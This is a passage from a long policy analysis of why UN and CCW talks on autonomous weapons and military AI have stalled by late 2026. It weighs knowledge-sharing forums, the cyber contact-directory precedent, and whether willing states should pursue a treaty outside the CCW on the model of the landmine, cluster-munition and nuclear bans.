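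Lack of money can delay talks on autonomous weapons. The CCW's parties pay for their own meetings, and in 2017 they had to cancel the expert group's planned first session because several governments had not paid their share. Tight budgets may also make governments prefer a three-day exchange to a permanent body.

There is little sign that money decided anything in November 2026. The delegates argued about the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions", which added no expense. The American plan for a voluntary text would have required ten days of meetings a year, as many as the mandate the parties adopted. A shortage of UN funds could hardly have affected endorsements at A Coruña, because Spain was the host.

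### Which cause explains which failure?

| Failure | Main cause | Part played by rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty mandate from the CCW in 2021 or 2026 | The consensus rule, used by governments that wanted no treaty | Moderate: it is one reason they wanted none |
| Safeguards dropped in September 2026 | Military use of AI, and the wish of each state to set its own rules | Moderate: Russia and the United States are arming against different rivals |
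| American votes against UN texts on military AI since 2025 | A wider retreat from UN agreements | Small |
| American refusal to endorse the 2026 REAIM document | The same retreat | Small to moderate |
| Chinese refusal to endorse it | Probably the wish to develop weapons freely while catching up | Large |
| No published American and Chinese limits on autonomous weapons | Distrust, and the difficulty of verification | Large |

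Judgments about motives are less certain than those about procedure. Russia's objection clearly stopped the mandate, but outsiders have to infer why Russia objected, and it may have had several reasons. An American or Russian offer to accept limits if the other side agreed to inspections would strengthen the case that rivalry explains the deadlock, but neither government appears to have made one in these talks.

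The causes also call for different remedies. A majority vote in November would have opened treaty negotiations, but the United States and Russia could have stayed away. A new American president might vote as the United States did in 2024, but Russia could still block agreement in the CCW. The great powers would keep to limits on their own weapons only if they wanted those limits and could detect cheating within months. Changing the procedure or the president cannot provide those conditions.

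## Can a forum that cannot agree on rules still spread knowledge and keep rivals talking?

A forum that cannot agree on rules can still spread knowledge, and countries with little military AI of their own have the most to gain. But it can keep rivals talking only if they attend. The United States stayed away from the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026, so its officials could not question the Russian and Chinese delegates there or answer questions about American practice.

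There is little evidence even that such forums spread knowledge. Organisers mostly report attendance and publications, which are easier to count than changes in how an army tests or buys weapons.

### What can talks do without rules?

Governments that disagree about limits on military AI can still agree on definitions, show one another how they check weapons, train officials from countries with few specialists, and get to know the people they would have to call in a crisis. A forum may do one of these things well and another badly.

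| Function | Weak evidence that it works | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Delegates discuss a term | Governments use the same definition in later policies and drafts |
| Passing on practice | A government presents its method | Another government adopts the method, or finds a fault in its own |
| Training | Officials attend a course | They later write a policy, question a supplier or turn down a bad contract |
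| Contact between rivals | Both countries' officials sit in the same room | They reach each other during an incident and clear up a mistake |

Governments can waste a lot of time when they use terms differently. One might describe its targeting software as decision support because an officer approves every strike, while another calls the same software autonomous because the officer approves one strike a minute and cannot study any of them. The two could argue for days over a ban on autonomous weapons without noticing that they disagree about which systems it covers. The CCW expert group's draft at least gave governments a common description to argue from.

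Legal review is one practice that armies can learn from each other. Before a government fields a new weapon, its lawyers ask whether troops can aim it at a particular military target, what harm it is likely to do in the expected conditions, and whether any treaty bans it. AI complicates this review because a software update can change how a weapon behaves after the lawyers have approved it. Participants in UN meetings in 2025 discussed repeating the review whenever an army updates a system or gives it a new purpose, according to UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*.

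Most states have accepted a duty under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions to review new weapons, but only a minority are known to have a standing procedure for doing so. If more countries set one up after attending such meetings, and had not already planned to, that would be good evidence that the meetings help spread the practice.

Contact between rivals is one kind of confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to reduce mistrust and accidents. Governments can also give notice of exercises or exchange information about their policies.

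Irma Arguello argues in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* that such cooperation does not depend on trust. Arguello, who heads the foundation NPSGlobal and spoke at the June meeting, says the immediate purpose is to make each country's conduct more transparent and predictable. That is a realistic aim for rivals, because they can use a phone line without believing everything the other side says.

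### The June 2026 exchanges

The General Assembly called the meeting in a resolution that the United States and Russia voted against. The resolution's sponsors had already made the plan modest. In *The UN’s (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, writes that several delegations asked during drafting what kind of meeting they would be agreeing to. One suggestion was a series of webinars, possibly to save money, but the sponsors settled on "exchanges", a word vague enough for most governments to accept.

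Some delegations wanted assurance that the meeting would not prejudge their later positions, and one that it would have no official status. Others thought the UN Disarmament Commission, an existing body open to all members, could handle the subject. The American delegation repeated that it did not want global governance of AI at the UN.

#### Eighteen hours of discussion

The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), divided 18 hours into 13 sessions. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), served as the starting point. The time was divided roughly as follows:

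- **Life of a system:** four and a half hours on every stage from early design through testing, purchase and use to retirement
- **Next steps:** two hours
- **Training and cooperation:** an hour and a half
- **Terminology:** one hour
- **Existing and proposed rules:** one hour

Most of the remaining time went to general statements, current trends, links between AI and other technologies, and presentations of national and private projects.

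Many questions on the agenda were practical. Delegates were to discuss how armies test AI and what the tests miss, what expertise a government needs to buy a system wisely, and when it should withdraw one from service. Other questions were basic, such as what the "military domain" is and how AI safety differs from AI security.

UNODA planned to have experts from rival countries speak. It listed Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Kerstin Vignard of Johns Hopkins University in the United States for the session on terminology. Vadim Kozyulin, the Russian foreign ministry researcher who later defended the deletions from the CCW text, was to speak on current trends. The list also included Microsoft, the Turkish defence company HAVELSAN, the Indian drone maker ideaForge and an official from Kenya's defence ministry.

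#### Who came, and what they proposed

Many governments took part, representing every region, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (2026) by Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, who work for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International. But the paper reports that the United States, Israel and most of the big technology companies in this business did not actively participate. Klare says outright that the United States did not attend.

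The discussion ranged from targeting software to nuclear command. Many participants warned that AI could speed up combat until people had too little time to judge a situation, which could lead to civilian deaths or unintended escalation. Klare reports proposals that varied in strength from exchanges of information to a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, including a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people.

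Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) called for a moratorium on AI in the use of force, including decision-support systems, until states had agreed on rules and safeguards. It also called on companies to stop supplying such systems in the meantime. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure, and participants did not agree on a response.

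The participants largely agreed that they should meet again. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-jin, suggested that governments spend the following months considering what the General Assembly should do next. It is unclear whether the Assembly has since decided to hold a second round.

UNODA was to write a factual summary for the First Committee that would record the discussion but make no recommendations (UNODA, 2026). Governments that stayed away, including the United States, can learn from such a summary which ideas others raised. But it binds no government, and reading it is a poor substitute for asking a Russian or Chinese official what a statement meant.

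#### What the American absence cost

The meeting was best suited to discussing vocabulary, though an hour was too short to settle much. Joris and colleagues report that participants were still asking what "AI in the military domain" meant, and that more questions remained open at the end than had been resolved. The American absence did less damage on this topic than on others because the Pentagon publishes its main definitions, which other governments can compare with their own. However, American diplomats may later reject any wording they had no part in choosing.

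The American absence from Geneva did more harm to the sharing of practical knowledge. US forces used the Maven targeting system in the war with Iran, so American officers presumably know how much time people had to check its suggestions and how often they overruled them. Other delegations had no chance to ask about this. An American delegation might have refused to answer, but it could have explained how the Pentagon tests software or trains operators without disclosing anything about a particular strike.

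The companies' absence mattered for the same reason, because they build many of the systems and often know more about the data and tests behind them than the armies that buy them. Joris and colleagues complain that the official sessions hardly dealt with companies, and treated data as a neutral technical input even when it came from mass surveillance. Side events covered both subjects in more depth.

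Training depends less on Washington. Dutch or South Korean officials can teach a small defence ministry how to set up a legal review, and Kenya's experience may be more useful to its neighbours than the Pentagon's. But in an hour and a half, delegates could only identify what training they needed, and someone else would have to provide it.

Contact between rivals suffered most. Chinese and Russian officials could meet Europeans and Indians in Geneva, but none of them could meet an American counterpart at the sessions. Academics such as Vignard can pass on what they heard but cannot speak for the Pentagon. The United States and China also have their own channels, but these do not include Russia.

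Ong adds that the talks need defence officials as well as diplomats and lawyers, because defence officials decide how armies use AI and can credibly say what they will or won't do with it. Even if the US State Department had sent two diplomats, other armies might have learned very little from the meeting.

### UNIDIR and the training work

Much of the training and sharing of practices happens outside the large meetings. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, does a good deal of this work and has advised the hosts of all three REAIM summits.

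UNIDIR organised regional consultations on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and Kenya hosted the African ones in both years. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), the institute's report on the second series, collects national policies and governments' views on buying AI, responding to incidents and managing crises. UNIDIR says it also has figures on which assurances buyers care about most for different kinds of system. A ministry drafting its first policy can therefore see what others in its region have done.

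UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), published in October, cover the technical, legal and political questions that such a strategy must address. In November, UNIDIR (2026) reviewed the first six months of its new Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. The institute also scheduled its annual AI conference for the two days after the June exchanges so that people who travelled to Geneva could attend both.

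Most countries will buy military AI rather than build it. Arguello therefore wants training to focus on purchasing, and warns that a careless buyer can become dependent on a supplier. For example, a government that buys target-recognition software from abroad might find that only the manufacturer can update the system or read its records. It then could not investigate an accident without the company's help. Training officials to demand access to the records before they sign a contract would prevent this, and requires no international agreement.

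UNIDIR has also tried to reach suppliers. At the A Coruña summit, it launched its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines for companies, with the UN human rights office. Before the launch, the two bodies held a closed meeting with industry representatives on misuse, gaps in testing and other risks. In September, the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) held a two-day closed dialogue between states and companies on the lawful use of military AI.

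The funding of this work is a possible problem. UNIDIR depends on voluntary contributions, and its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (2025) lists Microsoft and seven governments among the supporters of the institute's technology programme. Microsoft also collaborated on the industry framework and sells software and computing services to armed forces. UNIDIR needs the company's technical knowledge, but guidelines that a supplier has helped to fund and write deserve an independent check.

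UNODA's own programme shows how fragile such work can be. South Korea paid for two webinars in March 2025, which drew 205 and 187 people, about half of them from governments. It also paid for a meeting of 33 delegates that July. Afterwards UNODA was still looking for money for the 2026 round.

These numbers show that officials want to learn about the subject, but not what they did with the knowledge. UNIDIR could find out fairly cheaply by asking participating ministries a year later whether they had changed a contract, a test or a legal review, and putting the same question to similar ministries that had not taken part.

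### Two proposals that states set aside

In the A Coruña document, states left out two proposals from the Global Commission's *Responsible by Design*: a permanent dialogue mechanism and a central network of experts.

The dialogue mechanism would give governments a regular place to meet. At present, each meeting depends on a new resolution or a willing host. A permanent body would need fixed dates, a small secretariat and some agreement on who may attend. Officials who came every year would get to know one another and could follow up on promises made the year before.

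The expert network would spread knowledge to governments that lack specialists. A defence ministry about to buy surveillance drones, for instance, could ask the network for an engineer who had tested similar software and a lawyer who had reviewed it. Someone would have to choose the experts, pay them and decide which requests to refuse, because a network that helped every army with every weapon would soon lose some of its funders.

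Judging by the CCW's estimate for its next expert meetings, a dialogue of similar size would probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, plus staff and delegates' travel. The expert network could cost less if it were only a list of names, or several times more if it ran courses in many countries.

RSIS argues that cost may explain part of the states' caution. Bjertén and Varella (2025) write in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* that the UN's cash shortage forced delegations in the autumn of 2025 to weigh the cost of their resolutions.

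Money is probably not the whole explanation, because a few hundred thousand dollars is very little for the defence ministries that would benefit. The drafting of the June meeting suggests another reason. Some governments wanted a guarantee that three days of informal talks would not prejudge their positions, and they would worry much more about a permanent body that could begin by comparing practices and later write standards.

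#### At the UN or at defence conferences?

Vestner and Cleobury (2026), researchers at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, think the June exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent forum for talks that are now scattered. They concede in *AI in the Military Domain* that this will be difficult because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to develop norms together.

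Ong suggests major defence conferences as an alternative. At the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Singapore, defence officials discussed threats to undersea cables and pipelines. A year later, several countries launched an initiative to develop guiding principles for protecting them. Ong thinks armies would prefer such a setting to the UN, where disarmament talks traditionally aim to restrict weapons.

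The example is an encouraging sign of practical cooperation, though launching an initiative is an early step. Defence conferences also bring the right people together. But Ong expects the work to proceed among "like-minded" countries, which leaves out the rivals. Such groups could develop good methods for testing AI, while the UN would still be the better place to include officials from hostile or very poor countries.

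### What the cyber talks achieved

The UN's talks on how states should behave in cyberspace have been going on for much longer. Russia first brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998, and expert groups began work in 2004. In 2015 one of these groups agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including one against knowingly damaging another country's critical infrastructure. The next group failed to reach agreement in 2017, and in 2018 the United States and Russia each sponsored a separate process.

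The talks nevertheless continued. In July 2023, while Western governments were arming Ukraine in its war with Russia, a working group open to every UN member agreed by consensus to create a global directory of contact points. Russia had been one of the idea's main promoters.

Each government may list a diplomat, a technical official or both in the directory. If servers in one country are attacking hospitals in another, the victim's officials can look up whom to call and ask for the servers to be shut down. The other government can help without admitting any role in the attack. UN staff maintain the directory and send test messages to check that the contact details still work.

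The directory opened in May 2024, and more than 100 states had joined by 2025, a high number for a voluntary scheme agreed during a war. It is much less clear whether the directory has helped in a serious incident, since replies to test messages show only that someone reads the inbox. There seems to be no well-documented case of two rivals using it to calm a crisis, although governments might keep a successful call secret.

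There is better evidence that rivals will use a direct line. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link between their nuclear risk reduction centres for cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about its interference in the American election. The message arrived, but it is hard to tell whether it changed what Russia did.

The norms have a poor record by comparison. In December 2015, months after the expert group's report, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia had agreed to the norms, so its participation in the talks did not prove that it would show restraint.

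Governments have since made the cyber talks permanent. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the working group told the First Committee in 2025 that the new Global Mechanism would include a group devoted to training and other assistance. Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026) reports that 61 states gave their general views at the Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026. Cyber officials therefore have the kind of permanent dialogue that the Global Commission wanted for military AI.

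#### Would a directory work for military AI?

UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) draws lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building from the cyber talks. A contact directory is the easiest part of those talks to copy. It needs few resources, it does not require states to agree on what is lawful, and the A Coruña document already suggests lists of contact points.

But cyber officials have more reason to contact their foreign counterparts. Computer attacks cross borders every day, and civilian agencies in rival countries sometimes want the same criminals stopped. Accidents with military AI would be rarer and more sensitive. If a drone crossed a border and fired, the neighbour would first have to decide whether this was a software fault or an attack. Its contact would probably be in the other country's defence ministry, which might not know the answer and might not want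 to admit a fault in its weapons.

The United States and Russia both stayed in the cyber talks, even when they ran competing groups, but the United States skipped the only UN meeting so far on military AI in general. A directory without American contacts could still help India and Pakistan, for example, or two countries in the Gulf. It would be of little use in a clash between American and Chinese forces, and those two governments would need their own lines of communication.

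The main lesson from the cyber talks may be patience, since 25 years passed between Russia's first proposal and the agreement on a directory. Military AI is changing much faster than those talks moved. Governments could save time by copying the cyber directory's format now and leaving the harder questions for later.

### Three objections

#### Talk can replace action

A government that wants no limits can point to the next meeting as evidence that it takes the subject seriously. More than a decade of CCW meetings led in November 2026 to "more talks", in the words of an ABC News headline.

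In a statement described in CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*, Amnesty International, Access Now and other rights groups argued that human review becomes a formality when software produces targets too quickly for anyone to examine them. They wanted governments to stop using AI in military targeting and to disclose how they were using it. If they are right, a workshop on responsible targeting could make a harmful practice look acceptable.

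Defenders of talks can reply that most governments have no general treaty on military AI ready to sign, so the June exchanges did not replace one. The meeting also gave Privacy International a chance to propose its moratorium directly to governments. A supplier or a larger ally would find it harder to mislead officials who understand the technology, which should help if negotiations begin.

The objection is strong against the CCW, where most parties wanted negotiations and got another round of drafting, but weak against a three-day meeting that nobody had presented as a negotiation. The objection to the meeting would become stronger if the same governments met this way every year and could not name a policy or procedure that had changed. The rights groups are also correct that teaching armies to keep a person in the loop is not enough. A useful course would cover how many targets one officer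 can properly check in an hour and what to do when the software produces more.

#### Armies will not share what matters

Armies keep the performance of their weapons secret because an enemy could learn how to fool the weapons, and they would resist software inspections for the same reason. Officials are therefore likely to share general principles that everyone already knows and to keep quiet about failures, from which others would learn most.

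Closed meetings help somewhat. UNIDIR's talks with industry and UNODA's July 2025 meeting both used the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it. This protects speakers from embarrassment, but it does not keep military secrets safe, because people from other countries are listening.

Armies can share a method without sharing its results. A government can publish the questions its lawyers ask in a weapons review, or explain how it tests software in fog, without revealing how any weapon scored. Such methods are much of what a country with no procedure of its own needs. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle between the great powers, which already know the general methods and mainly want to know how well each other's weapons work.

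#### Shared knowledge may help rivals arm

Some knowledge makes weapons both safer and more effective. An air force that learns to test its target-recognition software well will hit fewer ambulances and more tanks. Developing countries also want more than advice. India, for example, asked for fair access to AI at the June meeting, according to NDTV. Governments that export the technology may see a military risk in granting that access.

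Rivals have sometimes accepted some risk to make the other side's weapons safer. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke publicly about the locks that prevent troops from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would install similar ones. The United States gained from better Soviet control because an unauthorised launch could have destroyed American cities. Much the same reasoning applies to a Chinese drone that might fire on an American ship by mistake.

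The analogy is imperfect because better testing can make a drone more accurate, while a lock does not affect a warhead's accuracy. But a UN workshop adds little to what the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces can learn in their own laboratories. The objection matters more for smaller armies, particularly those at war or with a record of attacking civilians. Organisers can teach such armies only legal review, record-keeping and how to question a supplier, and withhold data and code that would improve a weapon's aim.

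## Should willing states write a treaty without the great powers?

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could probably write one within two years if they negotiated outside the CCW. Other groups of states wrote treaties this way on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Persuading the countries that make the weapons to join would be harder. Many landmine producers accepted the landmine ban, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban.

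As of early December 2026, no government appears to have launched such a process for autonomous weapons. Supporters have good reasons to start preparing one, but weaker reasons to abandon the CCW before its expert group reports in 2028.

### Two routes to a treaty

#### A conference of like-minded states

In October 1996, 75 governments that favoured a ban on antipersonnel landmines met in Ottawa. Earlier that year the CCW had agreed on a protocol that restricted the mines without banning them. At the end of the Ottawa meeting Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, challenged the others to return by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), which recommends a similar approach to autonomous weapons, sets out the steps that followed:

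1. Governments discussed the developing text in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels between February and June 1997.
2. Those that wanted a full part in the final talks signed a declaration committing them to negotiate a treaty by the end of the year. Others could only observe.
3. Negotiators met in Oslo for less than three weeks in September. A two-thirds majority could change the text, but they never needed to vote.
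4. In December, 121 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

The declaration discouraged governments that did not want a treaty from taking part, but the talks still involved hard bargaining. The United States joined the talks in Oslo and proposed a geographic exception and looser definitions. Campaigners lobbied against these proposals, the other states did not accept them, and the United States stayed out of the treaty.

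Norway followed the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. It announced its plan on the last day of the CCW's 2006 Review Conference, which had refused to open negotiations. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed the goal of a ban, and 107 adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Norway and six partners wrote the drafts and revised them after each conference. They avoided listing every rival wording in square brackets, the practice that helped opponents weaken the CCW's mandate in November 2026.

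#### A mandate from the General Assembly

Supporters of the nuclear ban worked through the UN. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear weapons do to people and the environment. In 2015 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, failed to agree on a final declaration. The General Assembly then set up a working group, which recommended a ban, and in 2016 the Assembly voted to call a negotiating conference. Delegates met for one week in March 2017 and three weeks that summer. They adopted the treaty with one abstention and one vote against, from the Netherlands, which would have been enough to block it under a consensus rule.

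A conference called by the Assembly is open to every UN member, so organisers cannot ask participants for a pledge first. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons could attend and slow the talks, though the nuclear-armed states boycotted the 2017 talks on a nuclear weapons ban. The UN setting also gave campaigners less access. They could watch and speak in open sessions, but could not attend the closed meetings where negotiators settled the final text.

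| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called the talks | Canada | Norway | General Assembly, by 123 votes |
| Launch to adopted text | Just under 12 months | 15 months | About 7 months |
| States in the final talks | About 120 | 107 | 124 |
| Members | 162 (mid-2026) | 112 (September 2026) | 74 (October 2025) |
| Who stayed out | United States, China, Russia and about 30 others | United States, China, Russia and most other current producers | Every nuclear-armed state |

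These short negotiating times don't include the years of preparation, which were particularly important for the nuclear ban. But governments have already discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and they could start from the expert group's text. They would spend most of the negotiations on the prohibitions that the text lacks.

### The case for leaving

Human Rights Watch predicted in November 2022 that the CCW would at best produce a voluntary commitment on autonomous weapons. Four years later the CCW has not opened treaty negotiations, and a single objection could block them again in 2028 and at every later meeting.

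There are already enough supporters to start talks elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in August 2026. Even half of the 98 it counted at the Review Conference would be more than the 46 that began the cluster-munition talks.

A voting rule can change how governments bargain even if they never vote. A state that may lose a vote has a reason to offer a compromise early, while a state with a veto can wait for the others to give way, as Russia did in November. Supporters could also write a stronger text. Stop Killer Robots, for example, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the expert group's text does not include one.

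Judging by membership, a treaty made outside the CCW could still carry authority, though some diplomats worry that it would not. The landmine treaty was made outside the CCW, and in 2022 it had 164 parties, while the CCW had 126. States would also break no promise by negotiating elsewhere, because the CCW's guiding principles of 2019 call the convention "an appropriate framework", which does not exclude others.

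### Have bans changed countries that never joined?

Campaigners argue that a ban can influence the great powers even if they do not sign it, by making a weapon shameful to use and hard to sell. The evidence on landmines and cluster munitions gives this claim some support, but much of it comes from before 2022.

About 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. Most of those that stopped also joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so their restraint shows that members comply but is little evidence of how outsiders behave. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped making them without joining. American forces fought in Afghanistan and Iraq for years and, as far as is publicly known, used antipersonnel mines only once, in 2002.

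The treaty cannot fully explain American restraint, because the United States suspended exports of these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. It seems to have reversed that policy in late 2024, when it announced two transfers to Ukraine, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual survey by campaigners.

A similar reversal happened with cluster munitions. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016, citing the political difficulty of getting foreign sales approved. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had also stopped. But Mines Action Canada (2026), in its summary of that year's *Cluster Munition Monitor*, reports that Israel has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the Pentagon.

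The table gives the latest figures for countries outside each treaty. The landmine survey covers mid-2024 to October 2025, and the cluster-munition survey covers mid-2025 to mid-2026, though some transfers took place earlier.

| Countries outside the treaty | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the weapon or have not ruled it out | 12, of which 4 appear active | 18, with evidence of new production in 9 |
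| Transfers | United States to Ukraine | United States to Ukraine, North Korea to Russia |
| Confirmed or reported use by governments | Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea | Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Myanmar, Thailand |

The United States repeatedly announced transfers of cluster munitions, with at least seven between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Jurist's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. In August 2026, the State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026*.

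Russia's behaviour has worsened too. It has used landmines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and in 2023 it became the first country to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the landmine treaty, according to Landmine Monitor (2024).

Members of the two treaties have a much better record. Human Rights Watch (2026) found no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since governments adopted the ban in 2008. Members have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions, containing 179 million small bombs, and members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. These figures come from campaigners who want the bans to succeed, but the same surveys also report in detail on the production and use of these weapons.

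The bans therefore seem to have restrained some countries that had not joined them, while those countries had little need for the weapons. The restraint weakened when the United States wanted to arm Ukraine and refill its own stocks. The great powers already see a growing need for autonomous weapons, so shame alone would probably restrain them less.

A treaty might have more influence through trade. If it barred 100 countries from buying drones that lacked certain human controls, a Turkish or South Korean manufacturer might build those controls into every model it exports. This would not restrain what the American, Chinese or Russian armed forces build for themselves.

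### The case for staying

A treaty that the main developers reject might bind only countries without the weapons. In November the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, also important producers, had resisted them too (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument", although both had earlier called for a mandate to negotiate a binding one.

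A treaty written without the great powers would be more like the nuclear ban than the cluster-munition ban. By Human Rights Watch's count, two-thirds of the countries that had made or used cluster munitions took part in the talks to ban them. The nuclear powers stayed out of the 2017 talks on the nuclear ban, which Human Rights Watch sees as an advantage because the other states could write a stronger text. The text is stronger, but the treaty has not led any nuclear-armed state to give up a warhead.

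Leaving the CCW could also mean losing the one forum where the United States, Russia and China negotiate with other states about limits on particular conventional weapons. Human Rights Watch replies that states can negotiate a treaty elsewhere and continue working in the CCW. All three powers would remain parties to the convention, and no other state would have to leave it.

The history of cluster munitions shows a problem with pursuing both a strong treaty and a CCW protocol. In 2011 the three powers supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, including large American stocks. About 50 states blocked it because they feared it would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable. They may have been right, but as a result the three powers accepted no treaty limits on these weapons. Members of a strong treaty on autonomous weapons could find it just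 as hard to accept a weaker CCW protocol later.

The CCW has also produced a ban that includes all three powers, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The ICRC (2026) cites it as proof that governments can outlaw a weapon before its use spreads. The example supports both early action and patience with the CCW, which adopted the protocol by consensus, although armies hardly needed the weapon it banned.

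Even the campaign group Stop Killer Robots has called the convention an important part of the law that protects soldiers and civilians, and has urged governments to oppose attempts to obstruct its work. Those attempts would meet less resistance if most of the active members moved their diplomats and lawyers to another process.

Yet Russia's insistence on the CCW as the only forum suggests that a treaty made elsewhere would do its opponents some harm. Russia would have little reason to object to a treaty it expected to have no effect.

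### What the landmine withdrawals show

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia and cited threats to their security. In March 2025, Lithuania had become the first country to leave the cluster-munition ban, a decision 47 governments condemned.

The five governments want mines to slow a possible invasion by an army that uses them freely. Their decision to leave the treaty after many years as members is strong evidence that a ban is fragile when a member fears attack by a country that has not joined it. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply, and it now wants the option of using mines again.

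Ukraine was in a different legal position because a state at war when its notice period ends cannot leave the landmine treaty until the war is over. It therefore announced that it was "suspending" the treaty, which Landmine Monitor considers unlawful. The withdrawal rule exists to keep members bound when the treaty matters most, but it gives a threatened government a reason to leave before the fighting starts.

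Most members stayed in the treaty after the withdrawals. It still had 162 members in mid-2026, The Diplomatic Insight reported. All 31 NATO countries other than the United States had joined by 2024, according to Human Rights Watch. Of these, 26 remain, including Norway, which also borders Russia.

Poland and the Baltic states would probably not join a strict treaty on autonomous weapons while Russia stayed out, but they might accept a narrower one. The landmine treaty bans every antipersonnel mine, whereas most proposals for autonomous weapons would ban some types and regulate the rest. A country could give up drones that target people and keep drones that attack tanks. It could then defend itself better than under a complete ban, though its soldiers might still face Russian drones of the banned type.

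Alliances create a further difficulty. The cluster-munition treaty forbids members to help anyone with a banned activity, which matters for military alliances, according to a background paper from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026). Under a similar rule on autonomous weapons, Germany might be giving illegal help if one of its radars supplied data to an American drone that then chose its own targets. The cluster-munition treaty has an article that lets members take part in operations with non-members, and NATO countries would want a similar article in a treaty on autonomous weapons.

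### Are autonomous weapons enough like landmines?

A cluster munition is a physical object with a technical definition, so an inspector can open a shell and see whether it contains small bombs. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it does, and new software can change that.

Landmines are closer to autonomous weapons than this difference suggests. The landmine treaty covers mines that a person sets off by coming near or touching them, so its definition also depends on how the weapon works. An army may lawfully fire a Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls, with a hand-held switch, but it may not attach a tripwire to one. Governments have accepted this distinction since 1997 because they decided that what mattered was whether an operator or the victim triggered the explosion.

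The comparison also supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would resemble the landmine ban and be easy for the public to understand. A rule requiring "meaningful human control" over all other weapons would be harder to explain and apply, because people can disagree about how much control is meaningful.

Past treaties are less useful as guides to regulating autonomy itself. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten heavy submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and attack a single target. The governments that agreed to it treated a machine's ability to find its own target as a safeguard for civilians. The United States and Russia make a similar argument for autonomous weapons today.

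Compliance would be much harder to check than under the landmine treaty, whose members can count the mines they destroy. Mines also stay in the ground for decades, so investigators can find them and doctors can record whom they injured. A drone strike may not reveal whether a pilot or a program chose the target, so campaigners could struggle to produce the kind of casualty figures that put pressure on governments over landmines.

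The most important difference between landmines and autonomous weapons is probably their military value. By the 1990s many armies could replace antipersonnel mines with other weapons, and the mines' victims in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia were widely known. Autonomous weapons are becoming more useful each year, and much of the harm that campaigners fear has not happened yet. A treaty on autonomous weapons could still set standards for its members, but the landmine ban is poor evidence that the great powers would follow them.

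### What supporters have said since 21 November

Campaigners have been the most willing to go ahead without the great powers. Løvold wrote on the day the Review Conference ended that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to pursue rules "elsewhere", but he named no government that planned to. He quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI, who called the outcome an "empty agreement". Stop Killer Robots had said in August that willing states should go ahead even if others refused, and that starting negotiations mattered more than where they took place.

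The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has focused on what the rules should achieve. On 21 November it renewed its call for a binding treaty (ICRC, 2026). Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC does not appear to have recommended leaving the CCW.

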